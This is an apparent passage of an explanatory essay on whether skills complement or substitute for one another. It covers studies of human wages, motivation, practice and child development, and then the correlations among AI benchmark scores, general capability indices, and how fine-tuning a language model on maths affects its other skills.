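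He gives two reasons why these interactions are smaller than the 0.019 he found before. The people were younger, and limiting the original analysis to those ages shrinks the interaction by about 30%. The later survey also didn't ask about clubs and sports, so he relied on how outgoing people said they were, which shrinks it by about half. Together these would reduce 0.019 to about 0.007, close to what he found in the earlier group. But there is still no sign that the complementarity grew. Either the growth that Weinberger saw had stopped by the 2000s, or a couple of questions about shyness are too crude to show it.

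One of Deming's estimates, for the chance of having a full-time job, points towards substitution, but this is probably a ceiling effect, since about 85% of people already had full-time jobs. The interaction between cognitive and social skill was −0.7 percentage points in the earlier group and about −1.3 in the later one. In the later group, one standard deviation of cognitive skill added 7.6 points and one of social skill added 3.0. Adding both to 85% gives a 95.6% chance. If each skill instead multiplies the odds of having a job by a fixed amount, the chance is 94.2%, which is 1.4 points lower. That is almost exactly the interaction he found, so on the scale of odds the two skills are neither substitutes nor complements.

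According to Deming, jobs that demand a lot of both maths and social skill grew by 7.2 percentage points as a share of American employment between 1980 and 2012, and their pay rose by about 26%. Jobs that demand maths but little social skill shrank by 3.3 points, and their pay rose by about 5.9%. The growth of medicine and management doesn't explain this by itself, because jobs demanding social skill still grew strongly when Deming left out all managerial, health care and education occupations. The trend fits the idea that employers increasingly want both skills in one person, but these are data about jobs, so they don't show how much any particular worker gains from having both.

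*The Rising Return to Noncognitive Skill* (Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2022) reports similar evidence from Sweden, based on psychologists' ratings of young men at military enlistment. Between 1992 and 2013, the extra pay associated with strong noncognitive skills rose, and people with these skills increasingly went into occupations that demanded cognitive skill.

### Ability times motivation

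Management textbooks often describe performance as ability times motivation. Taken literally, this means that a brilliant employee who makes no effort achieves nothing, and that an extra unit of ability improves performance more for someone who tries harder. An additive formula would let strong ability make up for weak motivation.

Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability*, tested the formula by asking other researchers for their original data or for new analyses of it. Each of their analyses used 40 to 55 samples, with about 8,500 to 11,300 people in total. For job performance, the separate effects of ability and motivation accounted for about 91% of the variance the model explained, and the interaction for about 9%. Where there was an interaction, it didn't consistently take the form textbooks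 describe, in which ability matters more for motivated people. They concluded that the effects of ability and motivation add together.

The split between 91% and 9% is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the textbook formula is exactly true, and that ability and motivation are unrelated and each have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Writing a and m for a person's distance from the mean in standard deviations,

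performance = (100 + 15a) × (100 + 15m) = 10,000 + 1,500a + 1,500m + 225am

The two separate effects contribute a variance of 1,500² + 1,500², or 4,500,000, and the interaction contributes 225², or about 50,600. The interaction accounts for only 1.1% of the total, even though performance is a pure product. Nobody in this workforce has motivation near zero, where the formula would make a large difference.

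The interactions varied in direction, which would be better evidence against the formula if each study were large enough to show the direction reliably. The studies averaged just over 200 people, which is small for this purpose.

The formula also becomes additive on a logarithmic scale, and a supervisor's ratings from 1 to 5 have no natural unit to determine which scale is right.

Vancouver, Carlson and colleagues (2021) argued that ability and motivation should interact and that the usual regression is a poor test of this. Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues defended the regression in reply, in *Assessing and Interpreting Interaction Effects*. The theory is still disputed, but the practical implication for employers is clearer. Among people who actually get hired, someone high in ability and moderate in motivation will usually do about as well as an additive rule predicts, so employers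 don't need to turn away everyone who isn't outstanding in both.

*The relative importance of intelligence and motivation as predictors of school achievement* (Reschke, Becker and Spinath, 2018) pooled 74 studies of 80,145 people and found that achievement correlated at 0.44 with intelligence and at 0.27 with motivation. These correlations don't show whether motivation helps cleverer pupils more than others, less, or equally.

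### Practice

The best direct evidence that intelligence raises the gain from practice comes from chess. *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development* (Vaci, Edelsbrunner and colleagues, 2019) followed players over their careers. There were 90 players, according to ChessBase's *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?*. With the same amount of practice, more intelligent players improved faster, reached a higher peak and declined less in old age. The University of Graz, where some of the researchers worked, reported that numerical intelligence helped the most and that visual and spatial thinking hardly mattered.

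The outcome was the Elo rating, which runs from about 1,000 points for beginners to about 2,850 for the world's best player at the time. At every level, a player 200 points ahead of an opponent should score about 0.76 points per game, counting a draw as half a point. Each 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so Elo is a logarithmic scale. A complementarity in Elo points therefore also holds for the odds of beating a given opponent.

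Even so, intelligence is no substitute for practice, according to a University of Graz study. But the study had only 90 chess players, and they chose how much to practise. Players who improve quickly may enjoy chess more and so play more, which would make practice look more effective for them than it was.

*An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict the chess result. The researchers analysed 1.3 million answers from online practice systems in maths, science and language courses, from elementary school to college. For each student, they estimated the odds of answering the first question on a new skill correctly, and how much each further practice question improved those odds.

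Students had usually attended lectures or done some reading before they practised, but those in the lower half still began with about 55% of answers right, and those in the upper half with about 75%. Nearly everybody then improved at the same rate, about 0.1 per practice question in the log-odds of a correct answer. At this rate, reaching 80% takes about twelve questions from 55% and three from 75%, so the weaker students could catch up, but they needed four times as much practice.

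If starting level is a rough sign of ability, then the effects of ability and practice add on the log-odds scale. In percentage points, the two look like mild substitutes, because the first practice question adds about 2.5 points at a starting level of 55% and about 1.8 points at 75%.

The starting level is only a rough sign of intelligence, though, which Koedinger and colleagues didn't measure. More seriously, if Ruth learns twice as much as Colin from the same lecture, the analysis counts her advantage as a better starting level, not as faster learning. The 20-point gap at the start may therefore include a good part of what people mean by quick learning. The analysis also measures learning per question, not per minute, so a student who needs ten minutes for each question can have the same learning rate as one who needs two.

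Both studies may be right, since they looked at different kinds of practice. The online systems break a subject into small skills and correct mistakes immediately. A chess player who loses a game has to work out which of forty moves was the bad one and what to learn from it. Intelligence might raise the gain from practice mainly when learners have to teach themselves. Neither study tested this, but it would explain why students differ a lot in how much they learn from a lecture but only a little in how much they learn from a well-designed exercise.

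### Early skills and later teaching

Cunha, Heckman and Schennach (2010), in *Estimating the Technology of Cognitive and Noncognitive Skill Formation*, asked whether children who already have more skill gain more from further investment, such as books at home and outings with their parents. They used data on American children from birth to about age 14. A simplified version of their production function, the formula that turns inputs into skill, is

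next skill = [g × (current skill)^φ + (1 − g) × (investment)^φ]^(1/φ)

In the formula, g is the weight on current skill, and φ determines how easily investment can substitute for skill. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − φ). When the elasticity is high, extra investment can make up for a weak start. When it is close to zero, more of either input adds little without more of the other. The full formula also includes the child's noncognitive skills, such as self-control, and the parents' skills.

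For cognitive skill, the estimated elasticity was about 1.5 before the age of five or six and about 0.45 afterwards. For noncognitive skill, it was about 0.6 at both stages. The percentages illustrate the drop in the elasticity for cognitive skill. They show each gain when investment doubles from 1 to 2, with g set to one half, relative to what the child would have reached without the doubling.

| Elasticity | Gain for a child whose current skill is 1 | Gain for a child whose current skill is 2 |
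|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (early childhood) | 0.44, or 44% | 0.56, or 39% |
| 0.45 (later childhood) | 0.32, or 32% | 0.68, or 52% |

In later childhood, the same extra investment adds more than twice as much skill for a child who is already ahead as for one who is behind. In the first years, the child who is behind gains nearly as much in absolute terms and more in percentage terms. Early skill therefore complements later investment on both scales, while in the first years skill and investment are complements in absolute terms but substitutes in percentage terms. Cunha, Heckman and Schennach concluded that for most kinds of disadvantage it is best to invest relatively more in the early years.

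A test score has no natural unit, so researchers have tied the scale of skill to adult outcomes such as schooling. This only partly solves the problem. Freyberger (2021), in *Normalizations and misspecification in skill formation models*, showed that with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, the usual ways of fixing the scale restrict the results the model can produce, so changing the units of measurement can change the policy advice.

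Agostinelli and Wiswall (2016), who used a different method on American data in *Estimating the Technology of Children's Skill Formation*, found that early investment was substantially more productive for children with less skill. In their estimates, skill and early investment are substitutes even without taking logarithms. Both papers support helping disadvantaged children early, but their results differ on whether a child who is ahead at that age gains more or less from the same help.

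### Why the studies disagree

Many of the studies are also too small to detect an interaction of realistic size. Deming's estimate of 0.019 had a standard error of 0.006, with data on about 11,000 people. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, a similar wage study of 200 people would have one of about 0.045. If the true interaction were 0.019, about a third of such studies would find a negative one, and a study would need roughly 8,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A mixture of positive and negative results from small studies, like the mixture in the research on motivation, is therefore compatible with a modest complementarity.

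Restricted range makes interactions even harder to detect. Firms try not to hire people who are very lazy or very bad at the work, so employees vary less than the general population. If hiring halves the spread of both ability and motivation, it cuts the spread of their product to a quarter. The standard error of the interaction is then four times as large, and the study needs sixteen times as many people to estimate it as precisely. People who have played chess for decades and people who volunteer for laboratory studies are also unusual groups.

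Sorting into jobs can hide or exaggerate a complementarity. Suppose Ruth becomes the bureau's manager, at a much higher salary, because she has learned to get on with clients. A researcher who compares only people doing the same job will miss this gain, even though it is what the combination of skills was worth to her. Comparing people across all jobs captures the gain, but also the effect of anything else that helps people with both skills get well-paid jobs, such as useful friends or parents who could afford good schools. Deming follows the same person from job to job, which removes fixed differences between people but doesn't rule out that Ruth got the new job because she had recently become better at the old one.

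## Are AI models that are better at one task better at the rest?

Researchers have tested whether AI models that are better at one task are also better at others, using the same statistics psychologists use on people. The correlations between AI test scores are mostly stronger than those between human abilities, but much harder to interpret.

### Models as test-takers

Researchers start with a table of scores with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks). They put the columns on the same scale, correlate them with one another, and calculate how much of the variance the first principal component captures.

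Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide whether a further component is real. They shuffle each column separately, which destroys any connection between benchmarks, then recalculate the components, and repeat both steps many times. A component counts only if it is larger than nearly all of those from the shuffled tables.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) was an early large analysis of this kind. It compared 591 language models on 12 tests, which ranged from choosing the most likely ending to a story to econometrics. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human tests. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower abilities beneath it (reasoning, maths, reading and specialised knowledge), but a statistical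 model with all four gave negative variances, which are impossible. The data supported only one narrower factor, which combined reading and knowledge.

Studies of newer models have found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model versions from a public leaderboard as of July 2026, all with scores on the same 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the first component explained 79% of the variance.

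Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. (Its description of the method mentions only 15 benchmarks.) The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that two randomly chosen models will swap places between one benchmark and another about 23% of the time.

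### Why are the correlations so strong?

Part of the reason is that a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so chance affects its score less. But when Ilić and Gignac looked only at their six shortest tests, each with about fifty questions or fewer, the average correlation was still 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a typical human battery, since none of them measured spatial ability. That similarity doesn't explain the whole gap either, because the verbal parts of the Wechsler intelligence test correlate with one another at only 0.55 to 0.60.

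A more important reason is that models differ enormously in the resources that went into them. In the earlier example of advisers dividing their study time, one group's skills correlated at −0.29. If the standard deviation of their total study hours had been 60% of the average instead of 15%, the correlation would have been +0.74, even though each adviser would have faced the same trade-off.

AI models vary widely in size. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the average model had about 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), with a standard deviation of 19 billion. Bigger models tended to have higher general scores (a correlation of 0.54), and the gains were steepest below about 10 billion parameters. Because size varies this much, a correlation of 0.73 across models is compatible with a strict trade-off inside each one.

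A better test of the budget claim is to compare models of the same size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in model scores is largely a stand-in for size. According to Zhu, adjusting for size lowered the average correlation in that research from 0.64 to 0.48, so models that did well on one task for their size still tended to do well on others. But size is only part of the budget, because models of the same size can be trained with very different amounts of data and computing power.

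Developers of the leading models now rarely publish the models' sizes, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. After this adjustment, the general factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise. Later models also have better data and training methods, so adjusting for date removes some real improvement in ability.

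### One number for every model

If one number describes a model well, it should predict the model's scores on benchmarks of different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a scale on this assumption, which became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The researchers chose the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but the formula lets the researchers compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

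Ho and colleagues assume that a single number can capture a model's capability. They write that this "is of course not the case", but they chose the assumption for its simplicity. It works fairly well, and on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula accounted for 81% of the differences between models on average. But Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images, while Google's Gemini models did better.

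Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index even if it is very capable in its own field, and it also publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. For example, if a model has a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155, its maths results are what we would expect from a model with a general index of 160.

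Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what the index leaves out. It reports a principal component analysis of benchmarks created since 2023, using models with at least eight scores. The first component explained only about half of the variance, much less than in the other studies and close to the usual figure for humans. The benchmarks were also more varied than in those studies, including operating a computer, playing games and designing objects.

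A second component was on the borderline of what chance would produce. It gave positive weights to agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps to reach a goal, such as carrying out office work in a simulated company. It gave negative weights to understanding video and to the hardest maths benchmark. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

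The analysis shows that Claude models were worse at advanced maths than their general level would suggest, but the negative weights don't show that getting better at agentic tasks makes a model worse at maths. All the weights on the first component are positive, and the method requires later components to be uncorrelated with it, so those components must have some negative weights. The analysis also filled in each missing score with the average from the five most similar models, which may have made the models look more alike than they are.

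### Did general ability fall apart in 2024?

Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI rose and then fell. He collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the possible scores were missing. Nineteen models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition maths), HumanEval (writing code) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first component captured 90% of the variance in these 19 models' scores on the five benchmarks.

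Much of this comes from the fact that later models are better at everything. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, with slopes from 9 points a year on MMLU to 34 on MATH, and kept only the difference between each model's score and the line. These differences still correlated positively for all ten pairs of benchmarks, with an average of 0.71. The first component's share fell to 77%, as the formula for five tests predicts:

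(1 + 4 × 0.71) / 5 = 0.77

A model that scored unusually well for its release date on one benchmark therefore usually did so on the others. This is better evidence for a general factor than the 90%, because it compares each model with what was normal when it came out.

Krakauer then divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, this time without GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
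|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

He attributes the peak to all the companies following the same recipe in 2023, training larger models on more data. Later they diverged, and some began to sell reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering. In his view, models then began to differ along a second dimension, between searching deeply for a solution and recalling a broad range of facts.

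The samples are far too small to show this. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models on four benchmarks, the first component still explained at least 64% of the variance in one shuffle out of twenty. With only four models, this would happen more often. The 64% in the last period could therefore come from models with no general factor, or from an unlucky sample of models with a strong one. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't test the last period statistically. In the analyses he could test, he never found a second component larger than chance would produce.

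The fall from 92% in the second period to 80% in the third is somewhat better supported, and adding GPQA Diamond made the fall larger, from 92% to 77%. Krakauer reasons that the third period lasted only six months, so time can't have had much effect on its figure. But each of the five-benchmark figures comes from just seven models.

Ceiling effects might also explain some of the decline. Krakauer notes that a benchmark stops distinguishing between models when the best ones approach full marks, which would weaken its correlations with other benchmarks even if the models were as general as before.

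Krakauer considers his most consequential result to be a rotation of the first component, a change in how much weight each benchmark gets. Adding the model DeepSeek V3 to the sample turned the component by 6.4 degrees, far more than in any analysis of the four-benchmark set. But the cosine of 6.4 degrees is 0.994, where 1 would mean no change in the weights, so a general score computed with the new weights would rank models almost exactly as the old one did. The change also came from adding a single model.

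### What is left after removing the general factor

Krakauer's strongest claim is that "increasing capability on one dimension comes at the expense of another". He concluded this because, after he subtracted the first component, seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative. As we saw earlier, the subtraction alone would produce their average of −0.24, so that average is no evidence for his claim.

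He also found that four of the six pairs kept the same sign from one period to the next, and all four were negative. But with four benchmarks, the subtraction produces an average of about −0.33, so we would expect most pairs to be negative in any period.

After Krakauer removed the time trend and the general factor from the scores, the remainders for competition maths and graduate science correlated at +0.59, and those for school arithmetic and code at +0.53. The remainders for school arithmetic and graduate science correlated at −0.80. With only the time trend removed, however, scores on those two benchmarks correlated at +0.47, so models that were unusually good at school arithmetic for their date were usually good at graduate science too.

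Even this grouping could come from a single ability. Suppose five models have capabilities from 1 to 5, and their scores follow the formula behind the Epoch index exactly. An easy benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a hard one 4, both with a slope of 1.5. The last two columns show what remains of each score after we subtract the benchmark's average and then the model's average.

| Capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Remainder, easy | Remainder, hard |
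|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 1% | −10 | +10 |
| 2 | 50% | 5% | +4 | −4 |
| 3 | 82% | 18% | +13 | −13 |
| 4 | 95% | 50% | +4 | −4 |
| 5 | 99% | 82% | −10 | +10 |

The models differ only in how much they have of a single ability, but the middle one seems to specialise in easy questions and the best one in hard questions. This happens because, as ability increases, scores on the easy benchmark rise early and then level off, while scores on the hard one rise late. With two easy benchmarks and two hard ones, the remainders would correlate positively within each pair and negatively between easy and hard benchmarks.

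Krakauer found this pattern, and his two groups differ in difficulty, since he places the maths and science benchmarks at the "difficulty frontier". Zhu's data also suggest that curved scores can be mistaken for extra skills. When Zhu replaced the scores with ranks, which removes the effect of the curves, the general factor's share of the common variation rose from 74.5% to 94.5%. With a transformation that straightens S-shaped curves, it rose to 91.8%.

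This doesn't prove that the groups are an illusion, and companies probably do specialise to some extent. To show that specialisation from Krakauer's data, someone would first have to remove the effect of difficulty, and they would need many more than nineteen models.

### Four abilities instead of one

A single ability score can't capture how people and AI models compare. Most people do almost perfectly on some abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. In September 2026, a group of researchers therefore published an extension of the Epoch index that gives four ability scores to every model and to nine categories of human test-taker, from average people to committees of experts.

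In this extension, each benchmark has its own weights for the four abilities, and the same kind of S-shaped curve turns the weighted sum into a score. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most. One covers abstract puzzles, another scientific knowledge and reasoning, a third long agentic tasks, and the fourth older question-answering tests, which hardly anyone has run on recent models.

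Only 6% of the table was filled in, about six scores for each test-taker. At first, the researchers got different sets of abilities when they repeated the calculation, so they assumed that experts are at least as good as average people on every ability, and that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last. With these assumptions, all ten runs found the same four abilities, but four of the runs placed the human groups differently on agentic tasks.

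The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than the single-ability version did. Some of this improvement must come from differences between people and machines, so it doesn't show how much AI models differ from one another in kind.

Adding up abilities means that a strong one can make up for a weak one, which is doubtful for many tasks. Suppose a task requires finding figures on a website and then doing a calculation with them. A model that finds the right figures 95% of the time but does the calculation correctly only 10% of the time will get both steps right about 9.5% of the time. An additive formula with equal weights would predict 59%. For a model that gets each step right 95% of the time, the predictions are close: 90% if it needs both steps and 95% from the additive formula.

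The researchers tried two alternatives. The first assumed that a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation never converged. The second let abilities interact, so that having more of one changed the value of another. It converged only under heavy constraints, and its predictions were worse.

This is close to a test of whether AI skills are complements, but it was inconclusive. The formulas differ most for models that are very good at one part of a task and very bad at another, and there are few such models if scores mostly rise together. With about six scores per model, it is hard to estimate four abilities, let alone the interactions between them. The failed calculation is a sign of too little data, not evidence that a strong ability can replace a weak one.

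### How much does a single ranking miss?

Zhu predicted each benchmark from the other eleven, once using their plain average and once using three separate factors. Across all models, the three factors seem to add fairly little to the average. For four benchmarks that imitate paid work, the average accounted for 77% of the differences between models, and the three factors for 81%. The three factors were reliably better with simple linear methods, which predicted best, but the average was better with methods based on decision trees.

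*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) reports a similar test on individual questions. It compares a statistical model that gives each AI model a single ability with one that gives it two, one for science and technology and one for everything else. The two-ability version better predicted about 704,000 answers that weren't used to fit it, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the probability it gave to each answer was higher by only about 0.03% on average, in relative terms.

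But buyers rarely choose among all models. Suppose scores on two benchmarks follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.75, and a buyer considers only the top 5% of models by total score. By the same calculation as for Taleb's friends, the correlation among those models is about zero. Two of the best models would often rank in opposite orders on the two benchmarks, even if neither had given up anything to specialise. A ranking can therefore reliably separate this year's models from those of three years ago but be almost no help in choosing between this year's best two.

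Rankings can also change when the questions stay the same. Haznitrama and colleagues turned Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning with patterns, into 200 text puzzles. With multiple-choice answers, Grok 4 Fast solved 69% and GPT-5 solved 54%. When the models had to write out their answers, GPT-5 led by 60.5% to 55.5%. GPT-5's 5-point lead could be chance, but the 20-point swing between formats probably isn't. The researchers had switched off Grok's step-by-step reasoning for these puzzles because it used up the space for its answer, so the ranking may depend on settings as well as skill.

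### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one dimension captures so much of the variation between models. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which helps with every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers have to do unrelated work to improve each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for the work on all of them.

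The contingent world resembles the example of rich families who spend more on both houses and cars. It has no free lunches, because a company has to pay for every improvement on every benchmark. Progress would stay broad only as long as companies could afford to work on everything at once. In a deep world, work on one skill would also improve the others at no extra cost.

Benchmark scores look almost the same either way, so the size of the first component can't show which world we are in. Epoch's analyst takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced maths. Companies also spend heavily on specialised training data, which would be odd if one kind of training improved everything. But they might do so even if the benefits spread widely, since the data would still be a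 good way to improve a model.

Some AI models have been good at only one task, while others have been good at many. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models, trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, beat specialised programs on many language tasks.

The analyst proposes testing models on unusual tasks that no developer has trained for. If there is one deep ability, scores on these tasks should still correlate with general capability. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure a test is unusual for a model. Benchmarks that make the best models look bad also attract more attention, so the well-known unusual tests may not be typical.

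Haznitrama and colleagues came fairly close to this test by adapting three tests that psychologists use on people: the pattern puzzles, a search for hidden tokens, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. Across ten models, overall results on the three correlated at 0.86 with average scores on standard benchmarks, as we would expect in a deep world. But results on the picture version of the pattern puzzles correlated with those averages at only 0.09.

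With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.7, so this is weak evidence for a separate skill. The models also had trouble with pictures in general. People averaged 81% on the picture puzzles and about 44% on the text ones, while the models did better on text. A model that misreads the shapes will fail a reasoning puzzle however well it reasons, so its scores could hide a general ability.

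A developer could learn more by training a model on one skill and measuring what happens to the others.

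## What happens to an AI model's other skills when it is trained for one?

To test whether training a model for one skill weakens its others, researchers train copies of the same model in different ways and see how each copy's scores change. Correlations between finished models can't show this, because the models differ in size, training data and much else. Starting from copies of one model removes most of these differences.

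### Two fares and one number

Suppose a tiny model estimates the price of a journey by multiplying the distance by a single number, w. Taxis charge £3 a mile and buses charge £1. The number starts at 0, and the developers train the model only on taxi journeys, so w gradually rises to 3. The table shows the model's error on a one-mile journey as w rises.

| w | Error on a taxi journey | Error on a bus journey |
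|---|---|---|
| 0 | £3 | £1 |
| 1 | £2 | £0 |
| 2 | £1 | £1 |
| 3 | £0 | £2 |

Until w reaches 1, training on taxis also improves the bus estimates, which is called transfer. After that, every improvement on taxis makes the bus estimates worse, which is called interference. The same two tasks can therefore help each other early in training and harm each other later.

In a real model, each training step changes every parameter slightly, in the direction that reduces the error on the current task. For a small step on task A,

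change in B's error ≈ −η × (g_A · g_B)

Here g_A lists how fast A's error rises as each parameter increases, g_B does the same for B, and η is the size of the step. To combine the lists, we multiply them entry by entry and add the results. When mostly the same changes would reduce both errors, the total is positive and B's error falls. The fare model has one parameter, so each list has one entry. With squared errors, the entries at w = 0.5 are −5 and −1, and their product is +5. At w = 2 they are −2 and +2, and their product is −4.

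If the developers train the model equally on taxis and buses, w settles at 2 and the model is £1 out on both, because one number can't match two different fares. If they give the model a second number, v, which is added to w only for bus journeys, training can set w to 3 and v to −2, and the model makes no mistakes.

A model with enough capacity for both skills can still lose one. Suppose the larger model starts with w = 1 and v = 0, which is perfect for buses, and the developers again train it only on taxis. Training raises w to 3 but leaves v at 0, because v has no effect on taxi journeys, so the model now overcharges bus passengers by £2 a mile. AI researchers call this forgetting. Mixing a few bus journeys into the training would have prevented it. No mixture would have let the one-number model price both kinds of journey correctly, so only that model shows that skills compete for capacity.

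### Teaching small models maths

Some of the largest losses in other skills come from experiments on small language models. In *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) had a much larger model write 40 solutions to each of about 7,000 school maths problems. They trained four small models, of 250 million to 11 billion parameters, on the 130,000 solutions that reached the right answer. They then tested the small models on new problems of the same kind and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 26 difficult tasks, which they used to measure general ability.

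| Parameters | Maths before | Maths after | General tasks before | General tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3.0% | 13.4% | 24.2% | 3.1% |
| 760 million | 6.9% | 20.2% | 30.3% | 6.5% |
| 3 billion | 13.5% | 22.4% | 39.9% | 3.2% |
| 11 billion | 16.1% | 27.1% | 47.4% | 19.6% |

The models gained 9 to 13 points in maths but lost 21 to 37 points on the general tasks when they answered those directly. When they had to reason step by step first, their scores on the general tasks fell from 26–42% to practically zero. The largest model even got worse at one of the other sets of arithmetic problems, dropping from 39.7% to 35.6%.

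Fu and colleagues explain this by proposing that a large model's power is spread over many tasks, and that a small model can do well at one task if it concentrates its limited power there. The 11-billion-parameter model kept 41% of its general score while the smaller ones kept 8% to 21%, which fits the idea that larger models have more power to spare.

But the training consisted entirely of maths, so it left out the models' other skills, just as the fare model was never trained on buses. The timing also suggests forgetting, because the models lost their ability to reason step by step on general tasks as soon as the training began, while their maths improved gradually. If maths had been competing with the other skills for capacity, we would expect the loss to grow along with the gain. The direct-answer scores did decline gradually, so competition for capacity may explain part of the damage.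 To measure that part, researchers would have to mix general tasks into the training and see whether the models could keep both sets of skills.

### Does training on maths help with anything else?

In a later experiment with a slightly larger model, whether the model lost other skills depended on the training method. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, which has about 14 billion parameters, on about 47,000 maths problems.

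One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means it imitated examples, in this case correct solutions by a larger model, including that model's long reasoning. Another copy learned by reinforcement learning. It wrote its own solutions, and the training made it more likely to write ones like those that reached the right answer. The researchers tested both copies on maths, on other reasoning tasks such as coding and science questions, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a conversation.

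| Average score on four tests | Maths | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| After imitating solutions | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 where this table has 51.0, but the four scores that they list average 51.0.)

The copy trained to imitate solutions lost more than half of its score on tasks that need little reasoning. On a test of spotting made-up information, it fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on all twelve tests and beat the first copy on eleven of them, including all four in maths. Both copies were the same size and trained on the same maths problems, so the first copy's losses can't have been necessary for getting better at maths.

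The losses seem to come from learned habits more than from limited capacity. Huan and colleagues asked both copies for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets, then identified the words in each reply that the original model would have ranked lower at that point. The copy trained by reinforcement learning had 14 such words or word fragments, including "write" and "formally". The copy trained by imitation had 158, many of them "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". It had learned to fill its writing with second thoughts, which help with maths problems but make short emails worse.

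The table probably overstates how much training in maths helped other skills. Both copies started from a base model, which has learned to continue text but has had little training in answering questions. It scored only about 10% on each of two tests, one of planning and one of conversational questions. Both ways of training raised the planning score above 65%, and the imitator gained more than the copy trained by reinforcement learning. Much of that gain may have come from learning to give an answer in the expected form. On the other six tests outside maths, reinforcement learning added 6.8 points on average, about a quarter of the 26 points it added in maths. The imitator lost 14.5 points on the same six.

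That quarter is relevant to Epoch AI's question of whether models have one deep ability or many separate ones. We would expect larger gains outside maths if training could only raise a single ability, and none if the abilities were entirely separate. However, this result comes from one starting model and one set of problems.

Huan and colleagues also tested more than twenty publicly available models trained to reason. In most of those that did well at maths, the gains hadn't carried over to other fields, though they consistently carried over better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained by imitation. The models also differ in their data and developers, so the experiment with copies is better evidence about the training method.

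### Hand-built expertise against a stronger model

Developers can also specialise a system by building human expertise around it. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared one such system, o1-ioi, with a more general model. OpenAI built o1-ioi from the reasoning model o1 by adding extra reinforcement learning on programming problems and a human-designed strategy for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students.

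o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a contest problem. It also wrote 256 test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs. The system then ranked the groups using a learned score and test results, and submitted up to 50 programs, the limit for human contestants.

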